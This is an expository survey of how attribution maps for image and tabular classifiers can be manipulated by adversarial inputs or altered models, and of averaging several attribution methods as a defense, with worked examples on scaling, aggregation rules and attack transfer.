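# Combining several attribution methods to defend explanations against manipulation

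## Attribution maps, how they are manipulated, and the idea of combining them

An attribution method scores each feature of an input by its contribution to a machine-learning model's output. The scores for one input form an attribution map. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and software usually draws the map as a heatmap over the picture. If a network labels the photograph "dog", the map might be bright over the dog's face and dark over the grass behind it. For a loan application, the features are the entries on the form, and the map is a short column of numbers, such as −0.4 for existing debt, +0.2 for income and nearly zero for postcode. A negative score here means the entry pushed the model toward refusal.

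People read attribution maps to check a model's reasoning. A regulator may want to know whether postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity, led to a refusal. A doctor whose software calls a tissue image malignant may look most closely at the region the map highlights, and Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out that the doctor could use the map to choose where to take a biopsy. The maps are unreliable for these purposes if someone can change them at will, and a small deliberate change to the input or the model is often enough to do so. One proposed defense is to compute maps with several attribution methods and average them, in the hope that an attack tuned to one method fails against the combination.

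### How the methods compute their scores

Many methods for neural networks start from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each feature changed slightly. The plain gradient method, also called saliency, uses these rates (or their absolute values) directly as the map. It needs only one backward pass through the network, but an important feature can score near zero if the output has flattened out at that point. Guided Backpropagation modifies the backward pass by setting negative components to zero at each nonlinearity, which removes visual noise. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input, typically 10 to 50, and averages their gradient maps.

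Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, a reference input such as a black image that stands for the absence of the features. The method averages the gradient at points along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline. The resulting scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline.

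Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it backward through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer, where an image network holds a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

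LIME and SHAP can treat the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off and records the model's outputs. It then fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the average change in output when it is added to the features already present, taken over all the orders in which features could be added. The amount of computation needed for an exact score roughly doubles with each extra feature, so in practice software estimates the score by sampling. The software also needs values for the features not yet added, which it usually takes from a reference dataset.

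These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a small example, the model f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Each map is correct for its own baseline, so anyone who averages maps is averaging over different comparisons, even without an attacker.

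### Why a tiny change can redraw the map

Most image networks of the kind studied here use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. Its output is continuous, but its slope, which a gradient map displays, changes abruptly where two pieces meet.

For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) is a small ReLU network for positive inputs, since it equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (1.01, 1.00), its output is 1.01 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the first feature gets all the credit. At (1.00, 1.01), the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each feature by 0.01 therefore moves all the credit to the second feature without changing the output.

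Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) worked out the general version in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output fixed, while the gradient map changes direction as fast as the surface curves. To bound this change, they replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose sharpness depends on a parameter β. They proved that, between two points on the surface, the length-normalized gradient can change by at most β × C × (distance along the surface), where C depends on the network's weights. As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound grows without limit. This upper bound doesn't prove that maps do change abruptly; the evidence for that comes from their experiments.

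They picked a target map and searched for an image that minimizes

‖map − target map‖² + γ‖output − original output‖²,

where γ sets how strictly the output must stay put. The search uses gradient descent, which hits a snag: the second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere, so the first term gives the search no direction to follow. They therefore used softplus during the search and tested the finished image on the original ReLU network. On a standard ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly chosen images for each of six attribution methods (among them the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP), the maps came out close to their targets and the predicted class never changed. In one example a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. In another the map spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

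Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier attacked maps without prescribing every pixel of the result. Their attacks lower the scores of the highest-scoring pixels, move the map's center of mass, or concentrate the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a truck, the third kind of attack moved the focus to a cloud. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP that works from a reference input) on 512 ImageNet images, and found Integrated Gradients the hardest to attack. They also report that random noise of magnitude 8 per pixel, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in place but did not substantially change the map's overall shape. Measures based on the ranking of single pixels can therefore make a map look more damaged than it would to a person.

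The number of features also affects how easily an attribution map can be manipulated. Ghorbani and colleagues show this with a model that has a single nonlinear unit, g(w·x). If every feature shifts by a small ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the relative change in the scores is proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length one spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 color image, that sum is about 388, so very faint changes to each pixel add up. But the shift multiplies every score in this model by the same factor, so a map scaled to a fixed total would not change. An attacker can reorder the features only in a network with more than one unit. In such networks, the direction that changes the map most also tends to differ from the direction that changes the prediction most, which Ghorbani and colleagues checked by measuring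 the angle between the two on 1,000 small images. This difference helps an attacker change the map without changing the label.

Researchers disagree somewhat about why attribution maps can be manipulated. Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network, because its sensitivity really does differ between the original and altered images, and the gradient map is correct for both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, put more weight on a gap between the network and the attribution method. Each method captures one aspect of the network's behavior, so an attacker has to control only that aspect. This second view better supports combining methods. If the first view is right, an attacked gradient map contains no mistake for the other maps to correct, and several methods that all depend on the gradient may well change together. Both views are probably partly right,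 with the balance depending on how much the combined methods have in common.

### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

In the experiments above, the attacker controls the input and adds a perturbation too faint for a person to notice. In model manipulation, the attacker instead retrains or replaces the model so that its maps mislead while its predictions stay useful. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematization of attacks on explanations, adds that the altered model must either keep a similar accuracy or agree with the original model's predictions, since otherwise ordinary tests before deployment would expose it. An attacker may also control the reference data. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes attacks that alter or selectively sample the data from which SHAP computes its scores, without changing the model.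 Poisoning the training data is different because it changes the trained model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) now lists dataset manipulation as a separate threat.

The most powerful attacker in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme runs the whole system. This attacker can return the original model's predictions with explanations from another model, so the predictions remain unchanged.

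Input attacks commonly assume that the attacker has the network's full architecture and weights. Zhang and colleagues defend this as realistic because an attacker who can only send queries may still be able to train a substitute network and attack that. For a defense built from several attribution methods, it also matters what the attacker knows about the methods. An attacker may know of only one and optimize against it. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) considers a defender who has a pool of methods and does not reveal which one is in use. The attack then succeeds only as far as it transfers, meaning that a perturbation made against one method also works on another. The paper also considers an attacker who knows which methods go into an average, and in what proportions, and who attacks the average itself. An attack optimized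 against all the methods at once, or against their combination, is a joint attack. An attacker who knows the pool but not the defender's choice could also try a joint attack.

Attackers also have different goals. A prediction-preserving attack changes the map but not the model's output, as with the dog that received a cat's map. An explanation-preserving attack changes the output while keeping the map normal-looking. Zhang and colleagues built attacks of this kind for settings in which a person inspects the map to catch tampered images, and their test cases included skin cancer diagnosis. Ordinary adversarial images often produce odd maps that reveal the tampering, but their images were misclassified while producing maps that closely resembled those of the clean originals. Noppel and Wressnegger add the dual attack, which changes both output and map to suit the attacker.

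What counts as a good defense depends on the attacker's goal. The defender wants the map to stay the same under a prediction-preserving attack but to change under an explanation-preserving one, because an unusual map can reveal the attack. A combined map that barely reacts to changes in the input would do well against the first kind of attack and could be useless against the second. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that notions of robustness may conflict when adversaries have opposite aims, so calling a combination "robust" means little without specifying the attacker's goal.

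### Fairwashing

The most commonly cited motive is fairwashing, which means hiding discriminatory reasoning behind innocent explanations. *Fairwashing* (2019), by Aïvodji and colleagues, introduced the term and showed how to automate the practice. Their algorithm, LaundryML, generates many simple rule lists that imitate an opaque model and scores them on fairness and on how closely they match the model's decisions. A company can then publish a list that looks fair and reproduces most of the model's decisions.

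*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favors one demographic group without justification. The bank tells a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, but not that belonging to another group would have done so too. In an attribution map, the equivalent manipulation shrinks the demographic feature's score toward zero and puts income in its place. The decision stays the same, but the applicant loses the chance to contest its unfair grounds.

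In this example the attacker supplies the explanation, which is why Noppel and Wressnegger treat fairwashing mainly as manipulation of the model or of the whole system. A bank that wants to deceive will not adopt a defense against it, so averaging several methods could help only if someone else, such as an auditor, computes the maps on the model that actually makes the decisions.

### Averaging several methods as a defense

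In a 2018 preprint, revised in 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed deploying several complementary attribution methods together as a defense, but left the design to later work. Rieger and Hansen turned the idea into a concrete method. In their 2019 preprint, they averaged maps mainly to make them more accurate and treated resistance to attack as a second benefit. Their 2020 workshop paper, *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, focused mainly on the defense. The attribution methods that go into the average are its members, and the result is the combined map. Rieger and Hansen use the name AGG-Mean for the plain average of maps that have each been scaled to sum to one. They drew on ensembles in machine learning, where averaging several models can reduce both the variance and the bias of a single one, and on a related approach that Hansen and colleagues had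 pursued in neuroimaging in 2001. Researchers had also used ensembles to protect a network's predictions. Rieger and Hansen conjectured that an attack on one method's map exploits a spot where that method's scores change steeply, and that a perturbation aimed at such a spot will not transfer well to other methods.

They assume an attacker who knows the network completely and can alter the input but not the network, which they call more realistic than an attacker who can change the weights. Yet one of their motivating cases is a company that wants to hide discriminatory hiring, and such a company would normally own the network and could retrain it. Their defense fits an outsider who submits doctored inputs, such as an applicant who tampers with a scanned document, much better than it fits the fairwashing company.

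## Putting maps on one scale and combining them

To combine maps, a defender has to decide how to handle negative scores, put the maps on one scale, and choose a rule for merging each feature's scores into one. These choices also determine how far one manipulated map can shift the result.

Maps have to score the same features before they can be put on one scale and combined. A neural network usually receives an entry such as "employment type" as several columns, with a one in the column that applies and zeros in the others. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, use only the score of the column that applies as the score for the whole entry. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine LIME and SHAP with Anchor, which returns a rule such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments"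 instead of scores. They convert the rule by scoring each feature with the share of the dataset that falls outside the rule's range for that feature, so a narrow condition gets a high score.

### Signs

The defender can keep the signs, take absolute values, or set negative scores to zero.

An applicant may need the signs to see that existing debt counted against them. But scores of opposite sign cancel when averaged. In an example from Vascotto and colleagues, three members score a feature v, v and −2v. The mean is zero, which suggests the feature is irrelevant, although every member gave it a score with a magnitude of at least v. Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but hides whether the feature raised or lowered the output.

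Rieger and Hansen kept only positive scores in their ImageNet experiments. They tested the methods that produce negative scores with and without this filter and found a negligible difference in their metrics. Dropping negative scores is reasonable for locating the evidence for "dog" in a picture, but on the loan application it would remove the debt, which has a negative score, from the explanation of a refusal.

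The defender has to apply the same option to every member. If one member's map contains absolute gradients and another's contains signed scores, a feature with 0.3 in the first and −0.3 in the second averages to zero, even though the two methods may agree completely about it.

### Scaling

Attribution methods produce scores of very different sizes. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) combined seven methods for images. One of these, RISE, hides parts of the image and scores pixels between 0 and 1. Another, PolyCAM, extends Grad-CAM and can give any positive score, while SmoothGrad's scores were mostly small values around zero. Without scaling, the average of the maps was essentially the PolyCAM map.

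AGG-Mean's sum-to-one scaling works as intended if no score is negative, because each scaled score is then a share of the map's total. If scores can be negative, the total no longer measures how large the scores are. SHAP scores, for example, add up to the model's output minus its average output, so they nearly cancel when the output is close to average, even if individual scores are large.

The map (0.50, −0.48, 0.03) has a total of 0.05. Dividing by that total gives (10, −9.6, 0.6), which would outweigh any other map in the combination. If the map changes slightly, to (0.48, −0.50, 0.01), the total becomes −0.01 and the scaled map becomes (−48, 50, −1). Every sign has flipped, and the two largest scores are about five times larger in magnitude. An attacker could exploit this sensitivity even if the attribution method itself were stable.

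The usual fix, which *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses, is to divide each map by the sum of its absolute values and keep the signs. The two maps then become (0.495, −0.475, 0.030) and (0.485, −0.505, 0.010), which are as close together as they were before scaling.

A second problem remains, which also affects maps without negative scores. A map that concentrates its total on a few pixels gives each of them a much higher score than a map that spreads the same total widely. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels. A broad map marks 5,000 of them equally, a narrow map marks only 50, and both score zero elsewhere. The formulas give a marked pixel these heights:

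| Scaling | Broad map | Narrow map |
|---|---|---|
| Score ÷ sum of absolute scores | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Score ÷ square root of the sum of squares | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Z-score: (score − map's mean) ÷ map's standard deviation | 3.0 | 31.6 |
| Min-max: (score − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | 1 | 1 |

If the maps are scaled to equal totals, the narrow map's 50 pixels score a hundred times higher than the broad map's, so they rank highest in the average almost regardless of the other maps. Min-max scaling gives the maps equal peaks, but then the broad map adds a hundred times as much to the total. Mahlau and Nolde found that Grad-CAM and RISE, which have many high-scoring pixels, contributed more to their averages under min-max scaling. I doubt any scaling is neutral here, so the defender has to choose whether to favour narrow maps or broad ones.

 

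Min-max and z-score scaling also move the zero point. In a map that runs from −1 to 3, min-max scaling turns a score of 0 into 0.25, so a feature with no contribution appears to have one. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, warn that subtracting the mean or median can change the sign of a score. They also tried dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting anything. For all their scalings, they compute the statistics from a method's maps for a whole dataset rather than from each map separately. If a defender fixes the scale in advance on clean data, an attacker cannot change it by altering one input, an advantage the paper does not discuss.

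They also tested a scaling that subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. Statisticians call this scaling robust because outliers barely affect it, but here it gave the least stable combined maps of the three scalings. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues attribute this to the median and interquartile range not being smooth functions. Another possible reason is that most pixels in many maps score close to zero, which makes the interquartile range tiny and the scaled scores huge.

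On 2,000 ImageNet images, Mahlau and Nolde found that no scaling method did best on both of their tests, one of which inserts the highest-scoring pixels while the other deletes them. They recommend the z-score as the best compromise. Their tests use only the order of the pixels, so the z-score's shift of the zero point doesn't affect the results. Where signs matter, dividing by the sum of absolute values or by the square root of the sum of squares is the safer default, because it keeps each value's sign.

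### From several scores to one

Write Eⱼᵢ for the scaled score that member j gives feature i, and J for the number of members. AGG-Mean is

Ēᵢ = (E₁ᵢ + … + E_Jᵢ) / J.

Rieger and Hansen's second rule, AGG-Var, lowers the score of features on which the members disagree:

AGG-Varᵢ = Ēᵢ / (σᵢ + ε),

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the members' scores for feature i, and the constant ε keeps the division stable. They set ε to ten times the average σ over the dataset. With so large a constant the penalty is mild. A feature with no disagreement has a denominator of 10 average spreads, and one with three times the usual disagreement has a denominator of 13, so it loses less than a quarter of its score. In their test of how well the maps find relevant image regions, AGG-Var and AGG-Mean were never more than half a point apart on any of five networks.

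Rieger and Hansen did not test AGG-Var as a defense. Attacking it requires optimizing an expression whose numerator and denominator both vary. They considered this computationally undesirable and note that it also makes evaluation harder. This difficulty is not evidence of robustness, since a more patient attacker may manage the optimization.

The median takes the middle score for each feature. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) describes the mean as the map with the smallest sum of squared distances to the members, and the median as the map with the smallest sum of absolute distances. A member far from the others therefore pulls the mean in proportion to its distance, but moving it further away does not affect the median. Even if each map's scores sum to one, the medians may not, so the defender may have to rescale them.

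Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also consider the minimum and maximum. Both look risky as defenses. With unsigned scores, an attacker can hide postcode under the minimum rule by lowering its score in only one member. Under the maximum rule, the attacker can add a decoy feature to the combined map by raising its score in one member.

Rank averaging replaces each score by its position in the member's ordering and averages the positions. This removes the scaling problem but also discards the margins: scores of 0.51 and 0.49 yield the same ranks as 0.98 and 0.02. In an image with thousands of pixels near zero, most of the ranks are noise. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

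- Vascotto and colleagues rank by absolute value and give small scores extra weight, which pushes those features toward the unimportant end. They then multiply a feature's average rank by 1 + 0.15n, where n is the number of methods that disagree on the sign, so that disputed features drop down the list.
- Chatterjee and colleagues use the inverse square of the rank. First place is worth 1, second place 0.25 and tenth place 0.01, so the result depends mainly on the top of each list.
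- The Kemeny–Young rule, which Bhatt and colleagues mention, comes from voting theory. It picks the ordering that reverses the fewest pairs of features when compared with all the members' orderings.

Averaging ranks can still hide one member's disagreement with the rest. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) shows this for SHAP maps of five models that all perform well, where the average rank dilutes the ranking from the one model that differs. It instead proposes reporting that one feature matters more than another only if all the models agree, and leaving other pairs unordered. If this rule were applied to attribution methods, an attacker would have to reverse a pair in every member to create a false ordering, but could remove a true one by manipulating a single member.

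### Why the mean beats the average member

Rieger and Hansen support AGG-Mean with a standard result about averages. Suppose there is a true map T for the input. Each member's error splits into two parts:

Eⱼ − T = (Eⱼ − Ē) + (Ē − T).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(Ē − T) · (average of Eⱼ − Ē), which is zero because deviations from a mean always average to zero. What remains is

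average of ‖Eⱼ − T‖² = ‖Ē − T‖² + average of ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖².

The average squared error of the maps equals the squared error of their mean plus the spread of the maps around that mean. Since the spread cannot be negative, the mean is at least as accurate as the maps are on average, and more accurate unless all the maps are identical.

One feature is enough to check this. If the true score is 0.5 and two members give 0.4 and 0.9, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085. The mean score is 0.65. Its squared error of 0.0225 and the spread of 0.0625 add up to 0.085, as they should. But the better member's squared error is only 0.01, so averaging more than doubles the error for anyone who would otherwise have used that member. With scores of 0.4 and 0.7, the mean would beat both members because they err in opposite directions. With 0.8 and 0.9, the mean's squared error would be 0.1225,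 barely below the members' average of 0.125.

Bhatt and colleagues prove a similar bound for unsquared errors and conclude that aggregating explanation functions does better than using one alone. But the bound only compares the aggregate with the average member. Aggregating therefore isn't guaranteed to help a defender who knows which member is best, though it at least protects one who doesn't know from picking the worst.

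The result also assumes one true map on the same scale as the members, which fails when they use different baselines. The identity still holds for manipulated maps, so it offers no protection against attacks. If an attacker makes every member produce the same false map, the spread is zero and the mean has the same error as each member.

### How far an attack moves the mean

The following calculation is this text's own and not a published result. Suppose an attack shifts each of J scaled maps by the same distance d, and the cosine between any two of the shifts is r. A cosine of 1 means that the maps shift in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that the directions are perpendicular. The mean shifts by the average of the J shifts. Its squared length contains J terms of size d² and J(J − 1) cross terms of size rd², all divided by J²:

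(Jd² + J(J − 1)rd²) / J² = d² × (1 + (J − 1)r) / J.

The mean moves by d × √((1 + (J − 1)r)/J). With three members, that is 0.58d at r = 0, 0.82d at r = 0.5 and the full d at r = 1. If the attack moves only one of the three, the mean moves by a third of d.

Adding members has limited benefit because the factor approaches √r as J grows. At r = 0.5, ten members leave it at 0.74, and no number of members brings it below 0.71. Finding members with a low r matters more, but the attacker partly controls r, since a joint attack can search for a perturbation that moves the maps together.

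The assumption of equal distances also depends on the scaling. Suppose an attack moves all the marked pixels in the earlier broad and narrow maps to a new region that does not overlap the old one. If each map is scaled to sum to one, the broad map shifts by 0.02 and the narrow map by 0.2, so an attacker who can control only one member would prefer the narrow one. If each map is instead divided by the square root of its sum of squares, both shift by the same distance.

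Distance does not settle which feature ends up on top, and that is often what a reader looks at. Consider three members and four features:

- A = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)
- B = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1)
- C = (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1)

All three rank feature 1 first. An attacker changes A to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), then also changes B to (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1). The table gives the combined scores of features 1 and 2, in that order. For AGG-Var, ε is ten times the average spread in the original maps. For the mean rank, tied features each get the average of their positions, and the lowest mean rank is best.

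| Rule | Original maps | A changed | A and B changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGG-Mean | 0.567, 0.200 | 0.367, 0.400 | 0.267, 0.500 |
| AGG-Var | 0.869, 0.313 | 0.491, 0.517 | 0.366, 0.646 |
| Median | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Mean rank | 1.00, 2.50 | 1.67, 1.83 | 2.00, 1.50 |

Manipulating one member is enough to make feature 2 rank first under AGG-Mean, even though the mean moved only a third as far as A did. Feature 2 also ranks first under AGG-Var. If ε were equal to the average spread instead of ten times it, AGG-Var would have kept feature 1 ahead, 1.50 to 1.47, so the large constant removes most of the protection that dividing by spread might offer.

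The mean rank still puts feature 1 first, but only narrowly. If the attacker changes A to (0.05, 0.7, 0.125, 0.125), feature 1 drops to last place in A, its mean rank becomes 2.00, and feature 2 wins with 1.83. No change to A alone can flip the median in this example, because B and C keep feature 1 at 0.5 and cap feature 2 at 0.3. An attacker who controls two of the three members can flip the median too. The median therefore protects well against an attack on a minority of the members, but much less if most of them depend on the same gradient and shift together.

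### Choosing the weights

A weighted average gives some members more influence than others:

combined map = w₁E₁ + … + w_JE_J, with no negative weights and a sum of one.

Mathematicians call this a convex combination. Popoola and Sheppard use one inside MESD, a measure of whether a model's explanations are less stable for some groups, such as Black women, than for others. The user can set the weights or optimize them for the reliability of each method. Popoola and Sheppard cite Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that aggregation reduces vulnerability to adversaries, but neither team tested its combination against attacks. Bhatt and colleagues instead measured how much maps differ between neighboring data points.

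Bhatt and colleagues choose weights to minimize average sensitivity, the expected distance between the map of a data point and the maps of nearby points with the same prediction. They show that the sensitivity of a combination is at most the weighted average of its members' sensitivities. This upper bound is lowest when all the weight goes to the least sensitive member, but a mixture can have a lower actual sensitivity than that member because its members' changes partly cancel. For example, if the maps of two equally sensitive members always change in perpendicular directions, an equal mixture changes only 0.71 times as much as either.

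Bhatt and colleagues also optimize for simplicity, which they measure by the entropy of each feature's share of the total absolute score. The members (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each put all their weight on one feature, but their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), spreads it evenly over both. Bhatt and colleagues' algorithms look for a map between the members and the mean that is no more complex than any member. Such a map is easier to read, but entropy doesn't measure how well it reflects what the model does.

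The most developed approach is that of Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, who compute new weights for every prediction. They offer three objectives:

- AGG_robust minimizes the average squared change in the combined map when random noise alters the input.
- AGG_faith minimizes infidelity. For a random alteration of the input, the scores predict how much the output should change, and infidelity is the average squared gap between this prediction and the actual change.
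- AGG_opt minimizes the sum of the two.

Each objective is a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver can find the exact best weights for a given sample of alterations. For AGG_robust, the function depends on the lengths of the members' shifts and the angles between them, as does the formula for the shift of the mean. The solver therefore tends to give more weight to members that move little or in different directions from the others. Decker and colleagues also prove a weighted version of the error decomposition, which shows that the combination scores at least as well as the weighted average of its members' scores.

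For each of 500 ImageNet images, they estimated the weights from 50 random alterations and checked them on 200 new ones. On the VGG16 network, the average sensitivity (lower is more stable) was 0.424 for AGG_robust and 0.596 for the plain mean, AGG-Mean. The most stable single member, Guided Backpropagation, scored 0.515. The plain mean was also less stable than the best member on three of the other four networks. AGG_faith scored 0.644 on VGG16, less stable than the plain mean, so optimizing for one property can apparently worsen the other.

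Other schemes derive weights from several quality measures. Chatterjee and colleagues score LIME, SHAP and Anchor on faithfulness, stability and complexity, and weight each method by its distance from the best and worst values on those measures. Their stated aim is only that the combination should not be the worst on any measure. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues include a riskier method in their comparison, which trains a regression to predict hand-drawn outlines of the object from the members' maps. If a network recognizes dogs by the grass behind them, this regression may move the scores from the grass to the dog and conceal the flaw that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

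Weights that depend on the input also give an attacker something new to manipulate. In Decker and colleagues' experiments, the weight of a single method often ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across images. They optimized stability under random noise and did not test an attacker who searches for the worst change. Such an attacker could look for an altered image around which a manipulated method is very stable, and AGG_robust would then tend to give that method more weight. A defender can prevent this by fixing the weights in advance on clean data, but then cannot give less weight to a method that fails on a particular image.

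## Choosing which methods to combine

The formula for the mean's shift implies that adding a second attribution method protects the combined map only if an attack on the first method leaves the second's map mostly unchanged or moves it in a different direction. A defender therefore needs to know how well attacks transfer between the candidate methods. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments on convolutional networks, published between 2018 and 2020 by Zhang and colleagues and by Rieger and Hansen.

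### Attacking one method and reading out another

Rieger and Hansen ran VGG16, a convolutional image network, on 100 ImageNet images. They altered each image so that its Guided Backpropagation map resembled the map of a different image, the target. They then computed the LRP map of each altered image and checked how far it had moved toward the target's LRP map.

They measured similarity by mean squared error, Pearson correlation, and the overlap between the top 10% of pixels in the two maps. Even maps of unrelated images are somewhat similar, more so for some methods than others, so they subtracted the similarity that existed before the attack. For example, if an attack raises the correlation with the target from 0.2 to 0.9, its gain is 0.7.

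For most images, the attack gained more on Guided Backpropagation than on LRP. LRP is no harder to manipulate in general, since attacking it directly produced an average gain in correlation of 0.81, against 0.77 for Guided Backpropagation. LRP's map moved less in the transfer test because the attack targeted another method. The size of the difference is hard to tell because Rieger and Hansen present the transfer results as scatter plots with one point per image and give no averages. They also found that the squared error matched visible changes poorly, probably because a few extreme pixels dominate it, so the other two measures deserve more weight.

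Zhang and colleagues give actual transfer figures, for four methods on a ResNet, another convolutional network:

- GRAD is the plain gradient.
- CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, builds its map from the last convolutional layer.
- MASK searches for a small region of the image whose replacement with noise lowers the class score.
- RTS trains a second network to predict the map in one pass.

The table gives the L1 distance between the maps of the altered and clean images, based on the absolute differences between their scores. The paper's attacks are designed to preserve the map, so a small distance means that the attacker succeeded. The last column shows an ordinary attack, which changes the prediction and ignores the map.

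| Map read out | Attack on GRAD | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Attack on no map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An attack works well on the method it targets, with distances of 0.01 to 0.09. Most of the other distances are much larger, often close to those in the last column, so the attacker gained little on the other methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between methods seems low.

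However, attacks on CAM partly carry over to RTS, where the distance is 0.13 instead of 0.22, and to MASK, where it is 0.18 instead of 0.28. The transfer to RTS may occur because both methods rely on deep features, which RTS takes from a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Transfer can also differ by direction. An attack on MASK makes the RTS map far more abnormal than an ordinary attack does (0.74), while an attack on RTS leaves the MASK map somewhat closer to normal (0.20).

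The distances in the GRAD row are all small. Even the attack that ignores maps moves the gradient map by only 0.10, so a distance of 0.09 or 0.10 in this row is not evidence of transfer. The small distances do suggest that a gradient map would add little to a combination meant to expose this kind of attack, because the map looks fairly normal whatever the attacker does.

These figures don't apply to prediction-preserving attacks, where the attacker wants the map to change. Rieger and Hansen's experiment covers that case. Transfer was incomplete in both experiments, but in each one the attacker targeted one method and didn't try to affect the others.

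### Keeping the method secret or drawing it at random

If attacks transfer poorly between methods, a defender might not need to average. Rieger and Hansen describe a defender who keeps the method secret, and this defender could also pick one from the pool at random for each input. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, count at least 150 explanation methods and note that a defender could select one or several at random.

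Averaging is better than a random draw if large errors do disproportionate harm. Suppose there are three members, and an attack moves one map by a distance d without affecting the other two. A random draw gives the reader the shifted map one time in three and an intact map otherwise, while AGG-Mean always gives a map shifted by d/3. The expected distance is d/3 in both cases, but the expected squared distance is d²/3 for the draw and d²/9 for the average.

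Many readers, though, care about which feature ranks first. If the attack is too weak to change the average's top feature, averaging always works, while the random draw may fail a third of the time. A stronger attack can change that top feature, as in the earlier four-feature example, where changing member A alone put the wrong feature first. Averaging then always fails, but the random draw still works two times in three.

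Drawing a method at random protects less against an attacker who can try repeatedly. With three methods and five altered inputs, the chance that at least one draw selects the targeted method is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Random draws could also give the same applicant different explanations for the same decision on different days, which would be awkward to defend in an appeal.

A fixed secret avoids that problem but is hard to keep. Grad-CAM maps show coarse blobs, while plain gradient maps are speckled, so anyone who sees a few maps can probably guess the type of method. The defender also loses the protection entirely once the secret is out.

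Rieger and Hansen conclude that an average which includes the attacked method is more robust than replacing that method. Their averaged results support this if the attacker knows about the replacement and attacks it directly. If the replacement stays secret and the attack doesn't transfer to it, its map doesn't change, while the average still changes in proportion to the attacked method's weight. The main reason to prefer averaging is therefore that a secret replacement tends not to stay secret.

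### Methods from one family

Many of the methods in a pool of 150 are variations on the gradient, so the pool is less varied than one might expect from its size. Noppel and Wressnegger agree that attacks generally don't transfer between methods, but they report some transfer within a family of methods and when the attacker aims for it.

The families that matter for attribution maps are roughly these:

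| Family | What the map comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope of the output with respect to each feature | Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Propagation | The output score, passed back layer by layer | LRP, DeepLIFT |
| Activation | The network's internal feature grids | CAM, Grad-CAM |
| Perturbation | Changes in output when parts of the input are altered | LIME, RISE, MASK |

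The types of attribution method overlap. Noppel and Wressnegger note that SmoothGrad is both gradient-based and perturbation-based, and that Grad-CAM combines activations with gradients. Zhang and colleagues group the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and LRP together because all four depend on a backward pass, and they expect their attack on the plain gradient to extend to the other three.

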